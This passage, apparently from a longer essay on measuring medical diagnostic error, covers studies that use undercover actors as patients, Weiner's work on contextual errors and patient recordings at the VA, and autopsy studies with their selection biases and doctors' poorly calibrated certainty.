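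Prescribing did fall by 17 percentage points when the actor said they wanted rehydration salts, and by 25 points in pharmacies. One provider explained that parents who received only salts would "change the doctor". The researchers conclude that providers misjudge what parents want, because more than 1,100 caregivers who chose between hypothetical providers showed no preference for those who prescribed antibiotics. But those caregivers were also answering a kind of vignette. Parents may say they value kindness and low prices and still go elsewhere when their child is ill and the doctor offers only salts.

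The Indian results do not rule out money as a motive either. An actor who buys nothing removes the profit on one sale, but a private provider still wants the family to come back. LoJacono and Hopper (2025) title their paper *Provider misperceptions, not knowledge or profit, drive inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in India*, but in the text they exclude only "point-of-sale profits".

Banerjee and colleagues offer an explanation for the opposite mistake, doing too little. They found that the know-do gap was wider among providers who knew more. Private providers also earned more when they asked more questions and did more examinations, so laziness would explain the gap only if they valued their time at $94 a day, in places where men with secondary schooling earned about $7 a day. The researchers suggest that doctors hold back for fear of losing patients who suspect them of ordering tests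 for profit. A gynaecologist in Patna said that patients would run away if she told them at once that they needed tests costing 10,000 rupees, so she gave medicines first and brought up the tests later.

To test this idea, Banerjee and colleagues re-examined a well-publicised training programme in West Bengal that had assigned places at random. The training had little or no effect on what providers knew, yet those who took part treated actors correctly more often. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the training made patients trust the providers more. That fits their theory, but taking part may simply have made providers more conscientious, and the evidence that trained providers could charge more is imprecise.

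### From scripted visits to an overall error rate

None of these percentages is a clinician's overall error rate. The overall rate depends on how often each illness turns up as well as how often the clinician gets it wrong:

overall error rate = sum over all illnesses of (share of visits × error rate for that illness)

Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have symptoms like those in the TB script, and actors show the clinic mismanaging 60% of such cases. Those errors add 1.2 percentage points to the clinic's overall error rate. The actors provide no information about the other 98% of visits, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.2% to 99.2%. Adding scripts for angina and asthma would narrow the range only slightly. Researchers also choose serious illnesses that a few good questions will reveal, so they have no particular reason to expect the same error rate for rashes and sore backs.

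To check their results against ordinary practice, Das and colleagues watched the same clinicians with real patients and found very similar results. This supports using actors to measure how much effort clinicians make, since an observer can count questions, minutes and medicines. But the observer does not know what is wrong with the real patients, so the comparison cannot show that clinicians made errors at the same rate with both.

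Doctors can also respond correctly to the script by luck. Chinese county hospitals correctly managed 90% of the actors playing TB patients, almost always by ordering a chest X-ray. To find out whether the doctors suspected TB or ordered X-rays for everyone, Sylvia and colleagues showed them X-rays from real TB patients with matching symptoms. Only 32% of the doctors who had ordered an X-ray for an actor then mentioned TB as a possible diagnosis. If correct management had required a sputum test, the hospitals would have scored 5%.

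Most studies are much better at describing groups than individuals. In Madhya Pradesh, researchers planned to send each clinic in the main sample three actors, each presenting a different illness. If every clinician had a 40% chance of managing each case correctly, about 22% would fail all three visits and 6% would pass all three. A ranking based on those visits would separate equally good clinicians.

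Group results also need careful interpretation. Kwan and colleagues imagine a village with one excellent doctor and one hopeless one. The average doctor is mediocre, but if nearly everyone goes to the excellent one, the average patient receives very good care. When they weighted results from Patna by the number of people in each waiting room, the rate of correct TB management rose, while antibiotic use hardly changed. When the team of actors is small, differences between them can also distort the results. In Mumbai, actors who told the doctor they had heard the tests were free received a voucher for a free X-ray in 28.6% of cases, compared with 20.3% for those who said nothing. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the possibility that some actors were more persuasive than others.

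A rate measured in one setting is also a poor guide to the rate in another. Daniels and colleagues pooled 1,861 visits in four countries by actors presenting the same basic TB case. Clinicians ordered a suitable test in 4% of visits to unqualified private providers in Patna and in 90% of visits to Chinese county hospitals.

Researchers also use undercover visits outside medicine. Economists have sent testers to employers and landlords to look for discrimination, and to car dealers to compare the prices that different customers get. Das and colleagues point out that the car testers left without buying and that a dealer's first offer can differ greatly from the final price, whereas their own actors paid and took the medicine home. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office have posed as taxpayers and asked paid preparers to complete returns for invented households. Tax returns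 suit this kind of test because investigators can usually work out the correct refund beforehand, with less room for dispute than there is over how to treat a cough. But a preparer who gets an invented family's return wrong may still complete a retired couple's return correctly.

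## Errors that come from overlooking a patient's circumstances

A doctor can recognise an illness, prescribe the treatment that guidelines recommend and still make a mistake by overlooking a circumstance, such as a lost job or a sick relative, that makes the treatment wrong for that patient. Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and his colleagues call this a contextual error. They test for it by sending doctors unannounced actors who pose as patients.

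*Uncharted territory* (Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, 2012) describes a script in which an actor plays a patient whose asthma is worsening and who cannot afford the inhaler. The actor does not volunteer the money problem but drops a hint. Weiner (2014) gives an example of such a hint: "Boy, it's been tough since I've lost my job." The doctor should then ask how the patient has been managing and whether they can afford the inhaler.

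The Hospitalist's *Patients' Circumstances Count in Care Planning* (2008) describes a real patient with the same problem. He had lost his job, and the insurance from his wife's employer did not cover medicines, so he was using an expensive brand-name inhaler every couple of days instead of daily. The solution was a cheap generic. A doctor who missed the hint might have prescribed more medicine he could not afford.

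### Four versions of each patient

In a study published in 2010 by Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, actors posing as patients made 399 visits to 111 internists (specialists in adult medicine) between April 2007 and April 2009. The internists worked at 14 practices, mostly around Chicago and Milwaukee. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each in four versions. In every version of a scenario, the actor gave the same two hints, one medical and one about the patient's life. The versions differed only in what the actor said if the doctor asked about a hint, and in some versions the answer showed that the hint was unimportant.

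| Version | What questions would reveal in the asthma script | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Neither problem | 73% |
| Medical complication | Acid reflux | 38% |
| Complication in the patient's life | Patient cannot afford the inhaler | 22% |
| Both | Reflux and no money for the inhaler | 9% |

The doctors followed up on 63% of the medical hints and 51% of the hints about the patient's life. They usually had to ask in order to make a correct plan, but some asked and then did not act on the answer.

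Not all of the errors in the last three rows came from missed hints, since 27% of the plain visits also went wrong. If the same share of the other visits would have gone wrong anyway, about 30% of the remaining doctors adapted the plan to the patient's life (22 divided by 73) and about 52% adapted it to the medical complication. If doctors who caught one problem were no more likely to catch the other, 11% of the visits with both should have been error-free, and 9% were. The results therefore show no sign of a group of attentive doctors who noticed everything, although about a hundred visits per version is too few to rule it out.

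*Contextual Errors Lead to Avoidable Cost* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009) gave interim results for 98 of the doctors, in which the four percentages were 76, 29, 15 and 2. Adding thirteen doctors could hardly have raised the last three so much, so the team probably also changed how it scored the visits or calculated the percentages.

The researchers acknowledge that these are not error rates for ordinary practice, because they used only four scenarios and designed every visit to give the doctor a chance to make a mistake.

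### Unwarned doctors and warned students

*Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) estimates how much easier the task is for people who know that the patient is an actor, as in licensing exams. It compares the 111 internists with 59 final-year medical students who saw the same actors in the same cases, but in a test centre and knowing that the patients were actors.

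The internists did worse than the students, with odds of planning appropriate care (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) 0.43 times as high. If half the students had planned appropriate care, for example, about 30% of the internists would have. The internists' odds were 0.45 times the students' for following up the medical hint and 0.66 times for following up the hint about the patient's life.

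The groups differed in both experience and warning, so the comparison measures the effect of warning only indirectly. Schwartz and colleagues assume that internists are more competent than students, and at least as motivated to treat patients properly as students are to do well in a test that does not count. If so, the true effect of warning is larger than the gap between the groups, because the internists' experience hid part of it. They conclude that unannounced cases are at least 1.5 to 2.3 times harder than announced ones.

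However, students may be better at this task because they have recently practised interviewing patients and have nothing else to attend to in a test centre, so some of the gap may come from training or from working conditions in a clinic. A direct test would send actors to the same doctors with and without warning. The studies of the know-do gap did compare the same clinicians, and most also found worse care when the clinicians did not know about the test.

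### What the notes leave out

A contextual error is very hard to find in medical records, because the doctor who makes one does not know the fact that would reveal it. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, give the example of a diabetic patient who cannot afford insulin. The doctor sees high blood sugar, raises the dose and writes this down, so the decision looks reasonable to anyone reading the notes.

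*Uncharted territory*, by Schwartz and Weiner's team, estimates the cost of doctors' errors. The team had written the actors' scripts, so it knew which services each case required. It compared these with the doctors' notes and priced every missing or unnecessary service at the rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The errors in the 399 visits would have cost about $174,000. A reviewer who had only the records, without the correct diagnoses, could have identified $8,745 of this, or 5%. The total includes medical errors as well as contextual ones. A reviewer can miss medical errors because a doctor who makes the wrong diagnosis often records the right treatment for it.

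In the interim analysis, the median predicted cost was $194 a visit for contextual errors alone and $23 for medical errors alone. Doctors who made contextual errors were more likely both to leave out something the patient needed and to order something unnecessary. The costs are predicted because no actor went on to have the tests or treatment, and they depend on the researchers' own view of correct care. Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers assessments by unannounced actors, though they declared that it had not paid them.

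### Recording real patients

Weiner's team studied these errors in real consultations by asking patients to carry hidden recorders. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), 139 doctors in training agreed to let some of their patients record them, but did not know which ones. The doctors worked at two clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans.

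Real patients don't follow a script, so the researchers had to work out what the doctor should have discovered. One person first checked the patient's records for signs of trouble, such as missed appointments or a rise in blood pressure. If there were none, the researchers listened for clues in the recording. If either contained a clue, two other people listened to the recording separately. Before listening, they wrote a model question, such as what had changed in the patient's life since the diabetes was last under control. They noted whether the doctor asked something similar and whether the patient revealed a relevant circumstance, with or without being asked. They then wrote a model response and listened for a similar plan.

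The researchers reviewed 601 recordings and found 548 clues. The doctors asked about 32% of them, including 47% of the clues about missed medicines but only 17% of those about missed appointments. The recordings revealed 208 relevant circumstances, and the doctors took account of 123 (59%). They did not take account of the other 85, which is about 14 for every 100 recordings. Weiner has estimated that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters.

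Someone who did not know how the doctor had performed then checked the patient's records for up to nine months to see whether the original problem improved. It improved in 71% of the cases where the doctor had taken account of the circumstance and in 46% of the others. This suggests that the errors mattered to patients, but the study was not an experiment. Doctors may have dealt with the easiest problems, and patients who are open about their difficulties may also look after themselves better. Any fall in blood pressure counted as an improvement, and a high reading often falls by the next visit anyway, which may explain some of the 46%.

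Coders using this method agree 85% of the time on whether a plan was a contextual error. If each coder judged 70% of the plans to be sound, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.64. That is close to the Harvard reviewers' kappa for adverse events and much higher than their kappa for negligence.

The method still misses any circumstance that nobody mentions. The VA later ran a larger programme at six medical centres, where patients made 4,496 recordings between 2017 and 2019. Weiner and colleagues published enough detail about it to estimate how many circumstances the method misses. The recordings contained 6,860 clues. Clinicians asked about 3,768 of them and found a relevant circumstance behind 57%. Patients volunteered another 821 circumstances. Clinicians overlooked 865 (29%) of the 2,985 circumstances that were mentioned.

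If the clues that clinicians ignored had concealed circumstances as often as the clues they asked about, about 950 more circumstances never came out, and the share overlooked would be 46%. That is probably somewhat too high, because clinicians may have asked when they already suspected something. But the lower figure doesn't count circumstances that stayed hidden as overlooked, so clinicians can look better on it by not asking.

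### Telling doctors what they missed

The VA programme also tested whether feedback reduces these errors. About once a month, a colleague presented anonymous examples from the recordings at a staff meeting. The programme later added nurses, pharmacists and information on how the patients had fared. Four of the six centres started feedback at different times, in random order.

After receiving feedback, clinicians took account of 72% of the patient circumstances that came to light, up from 67% before. They also asked about more of the clues. The share of their patients admitted to hospital fell from 19.0% at the start to 16.5% after the fuller version of the feedback, but emergency visits did not change. Weiner and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 987 hospital stays and saved $25.2 million (95% confidence interval $23.9 to $26.6 million).

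That interval is much too narrow. After adjustment, the rate of hospital admission was 7% lower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 12%. If the saving is proportional to the reduction in admissions, it could be anywhere from about $7 million to $43 million. Even the low figure is far more than the $337,242 the programme cost, if the feedback did cause the fall in admissions. An improvement of five percentage points in addressing patients' circumstances seems a small cause for so large an effect, although the clinicians may also have improved in ways that the coders did not measure.

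*Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment in New Jersey, in which 59 doctors and nurse practitioners each agreed to receive four unannounced visits over 18 months from actors posing as patients. The actors made 217 visits between 2017 and 2019, and the clinicians received a report and a coaching call after their first two visits. Before the feedback, the clinicians did 46% of what guidelines recommended, and afterwards they did 56%.

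Most of the gain came from standard tasks. Good advice on giving up smoking rose from 24% to 58%, and detection of depression from 52% to 70%. The task closest to the asthma case was to find out why a diabetic patient was not taking medicine and do something about it. Clinicians identified the reason in 59% of cases before the feedback and 60% afterwards, and dealt with it in 51% before and 50% afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group for the actors' visits, so some of the improvement on the other tasks may have come from practice, or from clinicians being more alert after learning that earlier patients were actors.

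Schwartz and colleagues also compared insurance claims for real patients with claims at similar practices that had received no visits. Claims for diabetes rose less where clinicians had received feedback, and the researchers connect this with better treatment of the actors. But the clinicians had not improved at dealing with missed diabetes medicines, so the feedback may not explain the difference.

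The New Jersey recordings also showed that clinicians documented tasks they had not done. These made up 18% of the expected tasks before the feedback and 16% afterwards. A reviewer who relies on such notes will miss some errors of omission as well as contextual errors.

### An objection from Congress

In June 2015 Mike Coffman, who chaired the oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2015), wrote to the VA's interim head of health care to complain about Weiner's work. He objected that actors with invented symptoms had taken appointments from veterans and used up laboratory tests when the VA was already in trouble over long waits. He also argued that warning doctors about recordings had biased the results, and that the project could damage patients' trust in their doctors.

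Coffman also complained about the recordings by real patients. Staff had reportedly asked one veteran at least four times to take part, and some veterans feared the clinic would mark them as uncooperative if they refused. Some passed the doctor a handwritten note saying they were recording. Apparently none had signed a consent form.

Coffman's papers include the project team's earlier answers to the staff union. The team said the hospital's ethics board had classed the project as quality improvement, not research, so it did not need the board's approval as a study. Veterans volunteered after receiving an information sheet, the team removed all names before showing results to staff, and doctors faced no penalty for ignoring the results. The union had asked about the recordings, so the answers do not cover the lost appointments.

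Few appointments were lost. The 399 visits took place over two years, and only three of the 14 practices belonged to the VA. By comparison, the two clinics in the 2013 study had more than 115,000 patient visits in a single year. A veteran who had to wait longer may still object. Recordings by real patients avoid this problem. If the warning biased the results, it probably made the measured error rate too low.

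By the 2017–2019 programme, patients gave written consent, and most could choose whether to hide the recorder. Clinicians did no better when they could see it. This is only weak evidence that being recorded makes no difference, because clinicians who received feedback knew any patient might be recording.

Kelley, Weiner and Francis (2022) report in *Directly Observed Care* that clinicians are satisfied with recordings when managers use them for coaching and not for punishment. This does not show how patients feel about being recorded. In the 2013 study, 754 of the 1,799 patients whom staff told about the project declined during the consent process. If those patients were also more guarded with their doctors, the recordings would leave out many of the people whose circumstances a doctor is most likely to miss.

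## Autopsy studies, and how poorly doctors' certainty predicts what they find

Medical notes and recordings contain only what somebody noticed or said. A pathologist doing an autopsy can find a disease that neither the doctor nor the patient knew about, so autopsies are the strongest reference standard medicine has for many illnesses. But hospitals now do very few of them, and the choice of which bodies to examine affects the measured error rate.

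### Comparing the diagnosis with the body

Researchers take the doctors' diagnosis at the time of death from the autopsy request form, or infer it from the medical notes. The pathologist examines the organs, studies tissue under a microscope and gives a cause of death. Reviewers then compare this with the doctors' diagnosis and grade any discrepancy. In *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV*, a Brazilian study, two reviewers graded each case separately and consulted another pathologist if they disagreed.

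Most researchers use a set of classes that Goldman, Sayson and colleagues (1983) introduced in *The value of the autopsy in three medical eras*. Others later added a fifth class for complete agreement. Kalra, Markewich and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Quality and Delivery of Healthcare*, applied the classes to 441 adults who died in hospitals in Saskatoon, Canada, between 2000 and 2011:

| Class | What the autopsy found | Share of cases |
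|---|---|---|
| I | A missed major diagnosis; knowing it could have changed treatment and prolonged life | 11.1% |
| II | A missed major diagnosis; knowing it would not have changed the outcome | 6.8% |
| III | A missed minor diagnosis, linked to the final illness but not the cause of death | 8.2% |
| IV | Another missed minor diagnosis that might have mattered eventually | 21.1% |
| V | Complete agreement | 52.8% |

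Classes I and II make up the major errors. Doctors in Saskatoon treated one class I patient for a streptococcal infection, but the autopsy found *Blastomyces*, a fungus that needs different drugs. In a class II case, doctors attributed a jaundiced patient's death to a blood disorder and liver failure, but the autopsy found colon cancer that had already spread too far for treatment to help.

A class I error is not the same as a preventable death. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002), a review for the US government, counted a missed diagnosis as class I even if the original researchers had said only that it "might" have affected the outcome. Studies of preventable deaths usually required a better than even chance of a different outcome. The people grading the errors also know that the patient died, so hindsight bias can push them towards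 class I.

### How often autopsies reveal a major error

Goldman's team drew 100 autopsies at random from each of the years 1960, 1970 and 1980 at one Boston teaching hospital. In all three years, about 10% revealed a class I error and another 12% a class II error. *Misdiagnosis at a university hospital in 4 medical eras* (1996) reports a similarly steady rate at a German university hospital, where about 10% of autopsies in each of the years 1959, 1969, 1979 and 1989 revealed a misdiagnosis that had worsened the patient's prospects.

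Shojania's team updated its review in 2003, with Goldman as a co-author, covering 53 series of autopsies that spanned 40 years. The median rate of major errors was 23.5% among the 42 series that reported them, and the median rate of class I errors was 9.0% among the 37 that reported those. Rates of major errors ranged from 4.1% to 49.8%, partly because the series covered different kinds of patient. The lowest rate came from emergency patients in Massachusetts and the highest from people in Northern Ireland who died around the time of an operation.

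Roulson, Benbow and Hasleton (2005), in *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, pooled the published studies and found little improvement in the overall rate of discrepancies since the 1960s, even though scanners and modern blood tests arrived during those decades. But the number of autopsies fell sharply over the same period, so the crude rates from different decades cover different groups of patients.

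### The deaths without an autopsy

In the United States, the autopsy rate for hospital deaths fell from 41% in 1964 to 22% in 1975, according to *The autopsy* (Roberts, 1978). It was below 6% in 1994, the last year with national figures when the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published its summary of the Shojania review, *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*. *The autopsy is not dead* puts the US rate at under 5%. The rate in Saskatoon was about 6%. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) describes a worldwide decline. AHRQ attributes the decline to the way hospitals are paid, doctors' faith in modern tests, and many young doctors not knowing how to ask a family for permission.

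Suppose 1,000 patients die in a hospital, 50 of them have an autopsy, and 12 of the autopsies show a major error. The error rate among the autopsies is 24%. Among all the deaths it is at least 1.2%, if none of the other 950 cases involved a major error, and at most 96.2%, if all of them did. If the other 950 had the same error rate as the 50, it would be 24%. The autopsy results alone give no reason to prefer one of these figures over another.

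The same uncertainty affects trends over time. Saracci (1991), in *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?*, took Goldman's class I rates of 8% in 1960, 12% in 1970 and 11% in 1980, when 75%, 71% and 38% of deaths had an autopsy. He assumed that no one without an autopsy had a missed diagnosis, on the grounds that doctors skip autopsies when the diagnosis is clear. The rates among all deaths then become 6%, 8.5% and 4.2%, so a hospital that seemed to be getting slightly worse now seems to have improved. Saracci does not claim that the assumption is true, and he notes that the trend could flatten or reverse if it held better in some years than in others. Under the opposite assumption, that every patient without an autopsy had a class I error, the rate would be 31% in 1960 and about 66% in 1980.

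Selection also distorts more sophisticated-looking measures. In another of Saracci's examples, doctors recognise 90% of fatal cancers and correctly rule out cancer in 95% of other deaths. If the hospital performs autopsies on everyone diagnosed with cancer but only one in three of the others, it never finds most of the cancers that the doctors missed. The doctors then seem to recognise 96% of cancers and to correctly rule out cancer in only 87% of other deaths.

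The best protection against selection bias is to autopsy nearly everyone who dies. Zurich University Hospital autopsied 94% of patients who died in 1972 and 89% in both 1982 and 1992. In samples of 100 autopsies from each year, the rate of major errors fell from 30% to 18% and then to 14%, and the rate of class I errors fell from 16% to 9% and then to 7%. Selection cannot explain the fall, since the autopsy rate hardly changed. Even with no assumption about the patients who had no autopsy, the 1992 rate of major errors among all deaths must lie between about 12% and 24%, leaving aside chance variation in a sample of 100.

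### Estimating what the missing autopsies would show

Few hospitals are like Zurich, so Shojania's team used a regression to estimate the effect of selection. Every series had its own autopsy rate, and the researchers could see whether series with higher rates contained fewer errors. In the 2002 version of the model, the expected rate of major errors is

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ))

λ = −0.977 − 0.033 × (year − 1980) − 1.285 × (autopsy rate − 0.443) + 0.088 × country + case mix

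The average autopsy rate across the series was 0.443. Country is −1 for the United States and +1 for anywhere else. Case mix is zero for general hospital patients and 0.752 for surgical patients, whose autopsies revealed more errors. The model also includes a random term for each series, to account for differences between series that the other terms don't explain.

For general patients in a US hospital that autopsied 5% of its deaths in 2000, λ is about −1.22 and the expected error rate is 23%. If the same hospital had autopsied every death, λ would be −2.44 and the expected error rate 8%.

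The 2003 update gives a range of 8.4% to 24.4% for major errors and 4.1% to 6.7% for class I errors. The ends of each range describe different groups of deaths, so the ranges are not margins of error. For major errors, pathologists would expect to find a rate of 24.4% in the few autopsies that a typical hospital does, and 8.4% if they examined every death. In the invented hospital with 1,000 deaths, 8.4% means 84 major errors. The 50 autopsies found 12 of them, leaving 72 among the 950 patients who had no autopsy, a rate of 7.6%. On this estimate, the deaths that lead to an autopsy are about three times as likely to involve a major error as the rest.

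AHRQ describes the effect of selection as relatively modest, because each rise of ten percentage points in the autopsy rate lowers the odds of a major error by only 12%. Kalra and colleagues cite 12.4% from the 2003 update. If a hospital raised its rate from 5% to 15%, the model predicts that the share of autopsies finding a major error would fall only from 22.9% to 20.7%. The hospital would find nearly three times as many errors, about 31 per 1,000 deaths instead of 11. But going from 5% to 100% takes nine and a half such rises, which together cut the odds by 70%.

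These estimates assume that, after the adjustments, hospitals with high and low autopsy rates differ only in which deaths they examine. Hospitals that persuade most families to agree to an autopsy may also have more careful doctors. The model would then count their better diagnoses as an effect of selection, and the true rate for a typical hospital would be higher than 8.4%. The researchers call the estimate for a 100% autopsy rate an extrapolation. The trend over time is also an extrapolation, because most of the series date from the 1980s and early 1990s. The estimate for a "contemporary" hospital refers to about 2000 and does not reflect any changes since.

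After these adjustments, the 2003 update found that major errors fell by 19.4% per decade (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 33.8%) and class I errors by 33.4% (8.4 to 51.6%). The 2002 version had estimated falls of 28.0% and 26.2%, but the fall in class I errors could have been due to chance. Both versions, like the Zurich results, point to real improvement, but there are too few data to tell how large it was.

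### Other limits of the autopsy

Even if a hospital autopsied every patient who died, it would not find the errors made with patients who survived. Suppose that 100 people have a blood clot in the lung. Doctors diagnose 90 of them, of whom 5 die, and miss the other 10, of whom 5 also die. Autopsies on the ten dead patients would suggest that doctors miss half of all such clots, when in fact they miss one in ten. For illnesses that people survive, the bias goes the other way, because autopsy studies leave out mistakes like the one the GP made with the woman with the cough.

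To calculate how often doctors miss a disease, researchers also need to follow patients who survive. AHRQ reports that the reviewers found suitable studies for only five conditions. They estimated that doctors recognised 96 to 98% of heart attacks and 87 to 97% of clots in the lung. These figures probably overstate doctors' accuracy, because a patient whom doctors correctly cleared of a heart attack counts as a success even if nobody found out what was wrong.

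Pathologists also remain uncertain about the main diagnosis in 1 to 5% of technically adequate autopsies, according to AHRQ. In one Denver series of fetal deaths the figure was 46%. Saracci shows that a few false positives can distort the count of missed diagnoses, as they can when reviewers check medical records. In his example, 200 of 2,000 dead patients had lung cancer, and doctors had recognised 180 of them. If pathologists wrongly find lung cancer in 2% of the other 1,800 bodies, they add 36 false cases, nearly all of which the doctors seem to have missed. The doctors' apparent success rate then drops from 90% to 77%.

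Studies also differ in how they treat uncertain cases. *Comparison of Ante-Mortem Clinical Diagnosis and Final Autopsy Diagnosis*, a study of patients in Pretoria between 2013 and 2018, excluded them. The Saskatoon researchers had 20 cases with too little information to judge, and the percentages in their table add up only if they counted those cases as minor discrepancies or agreement. If all 20 had been major errors, the major error rate would have been 22.4% instead of 17.9%. Nobody has properly measured how often two reviewers would classify the same case the same way, and AHRQ expects their agreement to be fair to moderate at best.

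Finally, a discrepancy is not always a mistake. Some diseases produce unusual symptoms, and some escape even the best tests. In *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings*, class II includes patients who refused tests and patients who received the right treatment even though nobody had diagnosed the disease. Other discrepancies are closer to incomplete diagnoses than wrong ones. *Major discrepancy between clinical diagnosis of death and anatomopathological findings in adolescents* found major discrepancies in 26 of 85 young patients with chronic diseases (31%). In 15 of the 26, doctors had correctly diagnosed sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) but had not found where the infection started.

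Conversely, some mistakes leave no discrepancy. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis three days too late will agree perfectly with the pathologist.

Recent studies have done little to fix these problems, partly because they have so few autopsies. In Saskatoon the rate of major discrepancies rose to 26.3% in 2011, but that was five of only 19 patients who qualified for the study that year. Khaba and colleagues studied 51 South African autopsies from a laboratory database, all chosen because they showed a class I or class II discrepancy. Their sample can show which diseases doctors miss, but it cannot give an error rate because it leaves out the autopsies that agreed with the doctors. Among cancer patients, previous estimates of major discrepancies range from 16.6% to 59%, according to *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors*.

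Some pathologists now scan bodies by CT or MRI, which more families may accept than an autopsy. Scanning everyone who died in a hospital would remove most of the selection problem. However, scans generally show broken bones and bleeding better than blocked heart arteries or clots in the lung, which are among the conditions doctors most often miss. Scanning would therefore cover every patient who died, but with a weaker reference standard than autopsy.

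### What doctors' certainty is worth

Hospitals could manage with few autopsies if doctors knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful. In 1984 and 1985, Landefeld and others tested whether doctors knew this at a Boston teaching hospital and a community hospital in nearby Concord. Before each autopsy, they asked doctors how likely an unexpected finding was. According to Shojania and colleagues, the doctors' predictions had no significant relationship to the major errors the autopsies revealed.

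Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, studied 126 autopsies from an intensive care unit. They graded the doctors' certainty about each diagnosis by reading the records afterwards, so they may have misjudged it. Errors that might have led to the patient's death turned up in 8.7% of the cases with complete certainty, 10.0% of those with minor doubts and 10.5% of those with major doubts. The researchers conclude that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings. But they found only 12 such errors, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

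Several older European studies did find that certainty carries some information. Shojania and colleagues list them:

| Place and date | Errors when doctors were sure | Errors when they were less sure |
|---|---|---|
| 75 hospitals in England and Wales, 1959 | 16% | Higher |
| A Swedish hospital, 1970–71, patients under 70 | 15% | Higher |
| The same hospital, patients over 70 | 34% | Higher |
| Hospitals in South Lothian, Scotland, 1975–77 | 25% | Higher |
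| Leiden University Hospital, 1984 | 4% | 15% if "probable", 46% if "uncertain" |

Leiden seems to be an exception, where doctors knew very well when they were likely to be wrong. But only 133 of the 289 patients in the three groups there had an autopsy. If the percentages are shares of all 289, every patient without an autopsy is counted as correctly diagnosed. The 4% would then be too low, especially if doctors seldom requested an autopsy when they felt sure.

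Doctors' wish for an autopsy is an even poorer guide to whether it will contradict them. In a 1980 study by Cameron and others, cited by Kalra and colleagues, the autopsy contradicted the doctors in 15% of the cases where they would normally have asked for one and in 14% of the cases where they would not.

These results are hard to reconcile with the regression, in which the deaths that lead to an autopsy are three times as likely to involve a major error. Doctors may select risky cases without meaning to. In Podbregar's unit, patients who had an autopsy were younger, and doctors requested one more often when a patient without chronic disease had died of an unclear cause. The apparent selection in the regression may also reflect differences between hospitals. Most studies of certainty include only patients who had an autopsy. A doctor who feels sure but still requests one may have some doubt,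 which would make the error rate in the "certain" group higher than it is among all cases where doctors feel certain.

Written cases avoid this problem because the researchers know every answer. In one experiment, 118 American general internists diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. They received the information in stages, as they would in a clinic, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each stage. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors also asked for fewer extra tests, which could keep them from discovering a mistake. The doctors had volunteered for an online exercise with nothing at stake, and a 7 out of 10 may not mean that they thought they had a 70% chance of being right. Neither limitation explains why their confidence fell so little on the harder cases.

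### Calibration, and why auditors should check the cases doctors are sure of

Psychologists call people calibrated if their confidence, at every level, matches how often they are right. For example, about 60 of every 100 diagnoses that a calibrated doctor is 60% sure of are correct. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies and found that doctors' confidence did not match their accuracy well, whatever their experience. Some studies found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Experienced doctors did seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence in them. Aiyer and colleagues add that doctors who get no feedback may carry on as if they had been right.

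Some researchers in those studies measured calibration by subtracting average accuracy from average confidence. Others compared a doctor's confidence when right with their confidence when wrong, a measure called resolution. A doctor who is 80% sure of every diagnosis and right 80% of the time does perfectly on the first measure but has no resolution, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. Resolution is what matters for deciding which cases to check. The internists in the experiment did poorly on both measures on the harder cases.

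Hospitals that request autopsies only in doubtful cases learn nothing about the diagnoses doctors were sure of, which is where most of the errors are if confidence means little. Suppose doctors are sure about 800 of 1,000 diagnoses and doubtful about 200, and a hospital checks all the doubtful ones. With error rates like those in Podbregar's unit, 8.7% for sure diagnoses and 10.5% for doubtful ones, it would find 21 errors and miss about 70. With rates like Leiden's, 4% and 46%, it would find 92 and miss 32. Checking doubtful cases would then be a good way to catch mistakes, but 46% would be a badly wrong estimate of the overall error rate, which is 12.4%.

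Saracci recommends choosing deaths at random, with different sampling rates for different groups if necessary. The auditors could check 100 of the 200 doubtful diagnoses and 80 of the 800 confident ones. If they found 30 errors in the doubtful sample and 4 in the confident one, they would multiply the 30 by two and the 4 by ten. That makes 100 errors in 1,000 diagnoses, or 10%, whereas the unweighted rate among the checked cases is 19%. Most of the uncertainty would come from the confident group, because 4 errors in 80 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 12%, or 16 to 97 errors among the 800. Checking more of the confident diagnoses would therefore improve the estimate most.

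If some families in a random sample refuse an autopsy, the remaining cases are no longer random, so Saracci advises recording who is missing and why. He thought the plan was more practical than it sounds, because a high proportion of deaths in Trieste and Malmö already led to an autopsy. He also argued that a moderate unbiased sample is worth far more than a very large biased one. For example, finding 12 major errors in 50 deaths drawn at random from the hospital's 1,000 would put the error rate for all deaths between about 14% and 37%.

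## Reviewing medical records with trigger tools

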